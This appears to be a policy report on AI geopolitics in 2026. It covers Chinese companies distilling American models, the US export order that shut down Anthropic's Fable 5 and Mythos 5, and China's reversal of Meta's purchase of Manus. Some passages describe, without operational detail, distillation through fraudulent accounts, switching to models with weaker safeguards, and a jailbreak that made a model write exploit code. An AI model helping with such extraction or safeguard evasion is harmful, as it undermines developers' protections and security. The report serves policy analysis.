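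To put a company on the Entity List, the administration needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. In March Just Security urged it to list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as a first step, and to impose sanctions if they carried on. The administration has reportedly chosen not to list DeepSeek. The trade truce with China may be part of the reason, since Beijing has already shown it can retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

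Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would probably not have stopped it from distilling American models. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Z.AI in January 2025, partly over its role in modernising China's military, yet Anthropic still found the company distilling Claude in June 2026. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips and software, but does much less to stop someone from opening an account on its behalf under another name.

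On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommends ways for developers to detect and limit distillation but imposes no penalties. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. That rule will hurt some of the accused companies considerably, but it applies to Chinese developers whether or not they have distilled anything.

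### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

The most specific accusation came on 22 July, when Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, and used its outputs in Kimi K3. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use them.

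Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Chow reported on 22 July that Moonshot had released K3 the week before, which puts the release between 13 and 19 July, 34 to 40 days after Fable 5's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for fewer days than that, because Anthropic switched it off for everyone during part of that time to comply with a US government order.

Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion weights normally takes longer than that, and post-training and testing come afterwards. Moonshot must therefore have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 was available, and cannot have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. It could still have used Fable 5 to improve K3 in the last few weeks of post-training, when a fairly small set of good examples can help. It could also have started quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half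 its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September advisory repeated the charge that Moonshot had taken significant amounts of Fable 5 data, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic's report that month gives the charge only limited support. In the ten-day period Anthropic described, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot passed to Claude went to Opus, a less powerful line of models than Fable. Only one case of misuse in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It was a distillation case and may have been Moonshot's, but Anthropic also caught Z.AI trying to distil Fable 5's hacking skills.

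By February, Anthropic had linked Moonshot to millions of exchanges with earlier Claude models, early enough for Moonshot to use them in training K3. Moonshot very probably trained on Claude's answers, whether or not those answers included Fable 5's. The public evidence that they did is mostly the government's word.

### Breach of contract or theft

Distillation is harder to call theft than Linwei Ding's copying of internal Google documents, although American officials and companies often use that word. Google had never offered those documents to outsiders. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone who opens an account in a permitted country and accepts its terms, and an answer is hard to defend as a trade secret once the company has sold it. Copyright offers little help either, because American law requires a human author.

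Using the answers to build a competing model breaks the developers' terms of service, which in itself is a breach of contract. Toner suggests that trade-secret law might also apply where distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. That argument seems stronger for reasoning that Anthropic tries to keep hidden than for answers it openly sells. According to Just Security, the federal computer-crime statute may be a better fit, since companies used false credentials to get around access restrictions. Anthropic also reports that resellers opened accounts with stolen payment cards, which is a crime regardless of what the buyers did with the answers.

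These theories haven't led to much litigation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Just Security points out that criminal charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce. The US government could instead try sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, but that law covers theft of trade secrets, and it is unsettled whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets.

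American developers also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on text from across the internet, often without permission and sometimes against websites' own terms. After the February disclosure, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from China's armed forces. The first two points identify real differences in how the companies got the material and what its owners can do about it. But American developers have a stronger complaint about the fraud than about the copying, because none of the three points shows that learning from someone else's text is wrong in itself, and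 the developers have spent years arguing in court that it isn't.

### The models that missed their dates

The US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. Toner had told senators in April that it was probably not the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely. She pointed to their own inventiveness and to other ways of acquiring know-how, such as hiring and hacking. Counts of exchanges cannot settle the disagreement, because they show how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. A more useful test is what happens when distillation gets harder, and Reuters published the first substantial report on that in November.

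Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carried the Reuters report on the 26th, cites two unnamed people who said the model was behind schedule. One partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too.

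The same report describes a second threat, the new Commerce Department rule on overseas computing. Chinese developers had been getting around US chip controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

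The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed a November release, unless data centres had begun turning Z.AI away before then. The source blamed the rule for a possible further delay, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Safeguards against distillation therefore explain part of the first delay of one or two months, and any further delay would be mostly due to limited access to chips.

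Moonshot's larger predicted delay also depends on access to computing. The company expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, which would push Kimi K4 back to about mid-2027. Moonshot rents its training computing abroad, whereas Z.AI has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

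Restrictions on copying American models and on access to computing power may each increase the other's effect on Chinese developers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats extracting American models' abilities and renting foreign hardware as part of the same effort to overcome China's chip shortage. A developer that can no longer collect good examples from Claude has to produce more of its own, which takes computing power.

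The evidence on safeguards comes from a handful of anonymous people, and a company that has fallen behind might prefer to blame the Americans. Still, saying that safeguards against distillation slowed a model down means admitting that its developer relied on distillation, which is unflattering. The report makes it hard to dismiss distillation as marginal, but it doesn't establish that distillation is the core of what these companies do, because they kept working after the safeguards. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size because of a new design.

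The safeguards also did not stop distillation altogether. Reuters reported that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. Z.AI's staff had already made a similar switch after Fable 5's safeguards frustrated their attempt to extract hacking skills. They moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. When one developer protects its models well, distillers may therefore just copy a competitor's instead.

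## The US export order on two Anthropic models

A US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic shut both down for everyone, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to a running model, and it is still unclear whether the law allows this.

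### The rule on model weights that Commerce never enforced

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in its last days, in January 2025. The rule dealt mainly with chips but also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. By a rough calculation, a training run of that size would occupy 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send closed weights almost anywhere without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

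The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries could get almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists France, Germany, Italy and Ireland among the trusted partners. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top tier. Poland, a NATO member, ranked below non-member Ireland, although both are in the EU single market.

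Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce was ignoring it.

By June 2026, the administration had disowned the only entry on the control list written for AI models. Reviving it would not have helped much, because a control on exporting weights does not affect people who only use a model over the internet.

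### From release to shutdown and back

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too good at hacking for public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. On 9 June it released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Fable 5 has safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards.

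The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models that night and left its older ones running.

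The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but he did not mention Fable 5.

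Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic also promised to expand early access to its models for designated government partners. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

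### How a letter to one company can impose a licence requirement

Export controls usually apply to everyone and appear in published regulations. BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments first. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

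Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But a rule aimed at countries such as China and Russia is an odd basis for denying access to Canadians, and the firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

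The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. An Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's headquarters needed a licence, as did a customer in Delhi, but a colleague with a green card did not. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff from the models could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

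For ordinary users, the legality of the order depended on whether a foreigner who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets text back, but not the weights, the source code or the model's design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release", which BIS wrote in 2016 does not include merely potential access to technology.

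BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

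Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model itself. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs. The comparison is not quite fair, since Chinese companies have evidently found it practical to extract abilities from Claude through millions of exchanges. That is a reason to restrict bulk use by likely competitors, but it doesn't explain why a Danish accountant would need a licence to ask for help with a spreadsheet.

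Another possibility is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and working attack code might well qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. This reading would support controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

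| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would affect | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the files | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get past the safeguards | Arguably, if the answer helps develop a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, given BIS's own earlier advice |

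On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled on that claim.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality

An online service can usually estimate where a user is, but location is a poor guide to citizenship. A service that relied on it would mistake an American working in Paris for a foreigner and a French tourist in New York for an American. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately.

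Checking customers' passports would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use Claude without dealing with Anthropic directly. Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into the tool its programmers use to check their code. Anthropic can see that a request came from the bank's account, but not that the programmer who made it is a Brazilian on a work visa. An automated agent may send other requests with nobody at the keyboard. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace every internal tool that could pass requests to the two models and to check whether foreign staff or contractors used it, work that a large company could not finish in an evening.

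A nationality check would also have done little to stop a determined adversary, and the people most likely to lose access were those who answered truthfully. The Chinese developers whom Anthropic accused of distillation had used fraudulent accounts, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same.

The partial easing on 26 June was workable because Commerce approved organisations instead of sorting individuals, and let all their employees, including foreign ones, use Mythos 5. That suits a model with about a hundred vetted customers, but Fable 5 was, by Anthropic's account, available to hundreds of millions of people.

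### The jailbreak that Amazon reported

Officials never published their evidence. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of their reasoning. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein reports, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

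Anthropic later confirmed that the warning came from Amazon researchers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had a lot to lose from a false alarm. This makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed.

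There is much less public evidence that the models were reaching foreign spies. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, but notes that the report relies on a single source. If true, the report would help explain why Lutnick chose a regulation about military intelligence.

Anthropic responded on the night of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute,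 had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that almost nobody could release a new model if every developer had to meet this standard.

Prominent security specialists supported Anthropic in an open letter. They accepted that the models could find flaws and write working attacks, but said these abilities were far from unique, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Withdrawing the models therefore took a tool from defenders while leaving attackers with similar ones.

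Anthropic's 30 June account was somewhat less reassuring than its first. The company acknowledged that in one case the jailbroken model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is more serious than spotting one, though a single demonstration is still far from a usable weapon. Anthropic also built a safeguard that blocks the behaviour Amazon had reported and passes the blocked requests to its weaker Opus 4.8 model, which makes the service somewhat worse for legitimate users. The fix officials had asked for was evidently feasible. Cutting off every foreigner in the meantime is much harder to justify than the request for a fix, especially if GPT-5.5 could do the same work.

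### Was the order political?

Many people suspected, with reason, that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks had publicly called Anthropic "woke". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Officials reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

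However, OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would at first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, so officials were probably worried about hacking regardless of who built the model. They did treat the two companies differently, asking OpenAI to hold back a model before its public launch but ordering Anthropic to withdraw one that had already launched.

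Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser who has become a critic, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The administration's hostility toward Anthropic is well documented, but the evidence that it caused the order is circumstantial, and the alarm began with an Anthropic investor. Bad relations may well have made officials quicker to use their harshest tool. Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration disclaimed mandatory licensing in the executive order and then imposed it by another route.

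### What allies lost and how they responded

The order made no exception for allies, some of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. It made Anthropic disable an AI system that other governments depended on. A week before the shutdown, Trump had issued a memorandum requiring US security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their own people depended on.

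French politicians reacted especially strongly. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Other European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

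Governments mostly responded by asking for access. Anthropic had planned to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and it resumed that work with the US government after 30 June. The European Commission also wanted access to Mythos, and told reporters that in the meantime it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included in the process. He also wanted partner countries to apply similar standards alongside Washington, rather than have controls imposed on them.

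The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl reported in *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) that Anthropic had already released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners on 1 September, and that ENISA did not yet have it.

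The export order explains only a small part of that delay. It was in force for 18 days, and ENISA waited another ten weeks after it ended. The EU had been negotiating for access during that time, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic, the US government or the EU itself caused the delay. The cause matters to Europeans because, if Anthropic was responsible, a US promise never to repeat the order would not have got ENISA the model any sooner.

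### The argument for national models

Many Europeans concluded that they need AI that no foreign government can turn off. In their study of the episode, Woodward and Rogoyski compare this need with the one Europe faced in satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski think trust is a bigger problem with AI, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their home government.

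A national equivalent of Mythos would be harder to build than Galileo. A satellite system stays useful for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months, and the cost of training the best models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve, rather than try to match the leaders.

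Open-weight models are the cheapest of these protections, and nobody can switch off a copy that a country already runs on its own machines. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order made these models more attractive and that Chinese developers stand to gain. But China could stop its companies from publishing future models, leaving foreign users with versions that slowly become outdated. The best open models are also worse than the closed ones at hacking, which is what a government would want Mythos for. In the July test, the open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

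How urgent this is depends on how much a country's defences need the best model available. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a government can fix without Mythos. Losing access for 18 days disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work, but probably left few countries much less safe. A longer ban would be more dangerous if attackers had models of similar strength by then.

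Many governments are likely to combine American AI with alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that they would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from that outcome because it sells an alternative to American models, but the EU's behaviour is consistent with this. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on supply chains for AI and critical minerals, in the last week of June, while Fable 5 was still switched off.

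### The rules since July

Since lifting the order, Commerce has not published a general rule on foreigners' use of frontier models. Its main new AI rule, from November, covers Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. BIS attached the rule's licence requirement to the hardware, so it did not have to decide whether using a computer remotely is an export.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Closed weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS can still require a licence for them based on the recipient or intended use, and it can send another letter like the one in June.

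Developers and officials now largely decide through private arrangements who gets the strongest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public in September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know which abilities trigger a licence requirement. A published threshold would also give allied governments something specific to negotiate over, such as an exemption for their own cybersecurity agencies.

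## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

China also restricts the AI know-how that leaves the country. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its four-month-old purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese engineers had founded and then moved to Singapore. Both companies complied, and by September Manus's founders were running it independently again. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which could let officials intervene before a similar company leaves.

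### The move to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out long tasks, such as researching a market or booking a trip, with little supervision. The entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded the business in China in 2022, and its parent company, Butterfly Effect, launched the agent in March 2025. The agent relied on other developers' foundation models instead of its own, and the company's know-how was in the software around them. That software works out what a user wants, plans the steps, chooses tools and remembers what it has already done. A buyer would therefore get the code and a team that knew how to improve it.

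In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Benchmark's stake prompted a US government inquiry. In mid-2025 Manus moved its team to Singapore, closed most of its Chinese operations and cut staff.

Many Chinese start-ups have set up holding companies abroad. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that this gives founders access to foreign capital and looser rules on exports, data and investment, while they keep using Chinese engineers and selling to Chinese customers. Manus went further by giving up most of its business in China. This did not hurt sales, and by December its revenue was running at $100 million a year.

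Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. It planned to keep selling the service and build it into its own products, according to Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*. A Meta spokesperson said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China, Fortune (2025) reported. Those terms probably made the deal easier to defend in Washington, but they confirmed to officials in Beijing that a successful Chinese team was leaving permanently for an American competitor.

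### A one-line order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it and other departments would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. The authorities also reportedly placed travel bans on Manus's founders. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to reverse the deal under a law the commerce ministry had not mentioned. Its one-line decision was to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus project in accordance with laws and regulations", as translated in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

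The NDRC relied on China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI. The NDRC and the commerce ministry lead the reviews jointly, and an office within the NDRC runs them day to day. The system does roughly the same job as CFIUS in the United States.

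A foreign investor must notify the office before making any investment in the defence industry or near a military site. In other sensitive sectors, which include key technologies and important internet services, the investor must notify the office only if it would gain control. Owning more than half the shares counts as control, and so does having enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta bought all of Manus, so it had control.

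A review can have three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days. A full review takes about five months, and officials can extend the last stage. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already gone ahead, they can order it to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. China's Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final, so Meta had no ordinary appeal in China.

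### How the review reached a company in Singapore

The measures cover foreign investment in China, but Meta had bought a company based in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests two ways Beijing might justify its jurisdiction. It could argue that the original parent company still had a presence in China, or that the technology should never have left, so China never lost jurisdiction over it.

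The NDRC has not said which argument it used, and the choice matters to other founders. If jurisdiction depends on a remaining presence in China, a start-up could close its last Chinese subsidiary and then sell to any buyer. Closing subsidiaries won't help if jurisdiction depends on where engineers developed the technology.

Some evidence supports the narrower argument. The measures cover both direct and indirect investment, and The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Beijing wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state. Regulators must therefore have thought that Manus still had something in China. Zhou expects a broader approach, with officials looking beyond where a company is registered to where its technology, engineers, data and founders came from.

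The Next Web suspects that the NDRC kept its order short to avoid giving Meta grounds for a challenge in international arbitration. Even if that guess is wrong, the order's lack of stated reasons helps Beijing because founders who don't know where the limit is may stay well inside it.

### The tools Beijing did not use

The commerce ministry had pointed to export control in January, and there was a case for using it. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Zhan Kai, a lawyer at Yuanda Partners, thought Manus's software for planning, memory and tool use might match entries in the catalogue, according to Caixin's summary of its own report. If so, Manus may have needed a licence to move its code to Singapore, months before Meta made an offer.

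Violating export controls can also bring criminal penalties, which Trivium thinks Beijing may need if it wants to send a stronger message. But officials would have had to show that a particular technology was on the control list and that someone had sent it abroad without permission. Even then, punishing the people who moved the code would not alone have taken the company away from Meta.

Antitrust law offered weaker grounds for undoing the purchase, because Manus had largely left the Chinese market and Meta's social networks are blocked there. Regulators could still have argued that Meta would gain influence over AI services in China or control over technology that competitors needed. The security review did not require officials to show harm to competition or trace individual files.

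| Tool | What officials must show | Main difficulty with Manus | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment security review | A foreign investment in China threatens national security | The company had moved to Singapore | Reversal of the deal |
| Export control | Someone sent listed technology abroad without permission | Proving what moved and whether it was listed | Penalties, including criminal ones |
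| Antitrust | The deal would harm competition in China | Manus did little business there | Conditions on the deal, or a block |

Beijing had ways to apply pressure, although it was unclear whether it could enforce the order because neither company had its headquarters in China. The reported travel bans affected the people Meta most needed, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly companies advertising to consumers abroad. Neither company has explained why it complied, but fighting the order could have cost Meta far more than the $2 billion purchase was worth.

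### What Meta could give back

Beijing reportedly gave the companies several weeks to return everything to how it was before the purchase. Shares are the easiest part to return, as long as someone can pay for them. In early June, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). About a week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to pay $2 billion. These investors had sold to Meta six months earlier, so they would in effect be returning much of the money they had received.

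The companies also had to separate their computer systems. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. In an internal memo, Meta told its employees to move existing projects to its own systems. These restrictions began five weeks after the order and five months after the purchase, so engineers on both sides had plenty of time to learn from each other.

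Separating the user data took until late August. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told some customers that it would delete everything they had generated since the day Meta bought the company. It said this was necessary to comply with regulations in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. Customers could save a copy first and restore it two days later, when the deletion was complete. Since Manus accepted the same data back, the aim was probably to separate the two companies' records completely.

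Code is harder to return. Meta can delete its copies of Manus's files, but if its engineers had already built parts of them into other products, they would have to find and replace those parts. Someone who had read the code could also write something similar later. A regulator can check whether a shared folder still exists, but would struggle to tell whether a new Meta agent uses a planning method learned from Manus.

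The order could do least about the skills people had learned. Manus's engineers could go back to working for Manus, but Meta's engineers would keep whatever they had learned from them. Manus's staff may have learned from Meta too. They worked there for up to five months, with access to some of its internal systems, then returned to a company that was seeking money from Chinese investors. There is no public evidence that they took anything confidential, but the order may have brought China some American experience as well as returning its own.

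### Manus after the separation

By 1 September the founders Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao were back in control, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). The company was still based in Singapore, and its future ownership was unsettled, with Tencent discussed as a possible largest shareholder. In June Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have removed any doubt about Beijing's jurisdiction over a future sale.

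On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Benchmark was not among the investors named.

Manus did not disclose its new valuation. It had earlier sought $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). If the valuation came close to that figure, the order did the founders less financial harm than it first seemed to, although a stake in a private company is much harder to spend than Meta's cash. The same article reported that Manus planned to hire both in China and abroad.

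Beijing therefore got most of what it could realistically have wanted. Meta no longer owns Manus, Chinese investors are paying for its growth, and some of its new jobs will be in China. But the headquarters stayed in Singapore, and Meta kept whatever its engineers had learned.

### Clearance for American investment

Officials have also reportedly advised Chinese AI companies to seek clearance before accepting American investment. This would let the government act much earlier than it did with Manus, where an American firm led an investment round eight months before Meta bought the company. Foreign investors usually want to sell their shares eventually, and a large American technology company is an obvious buyer. Investors may also encourage a start-up to move its headquarters somewhere that makes such a sale easier.

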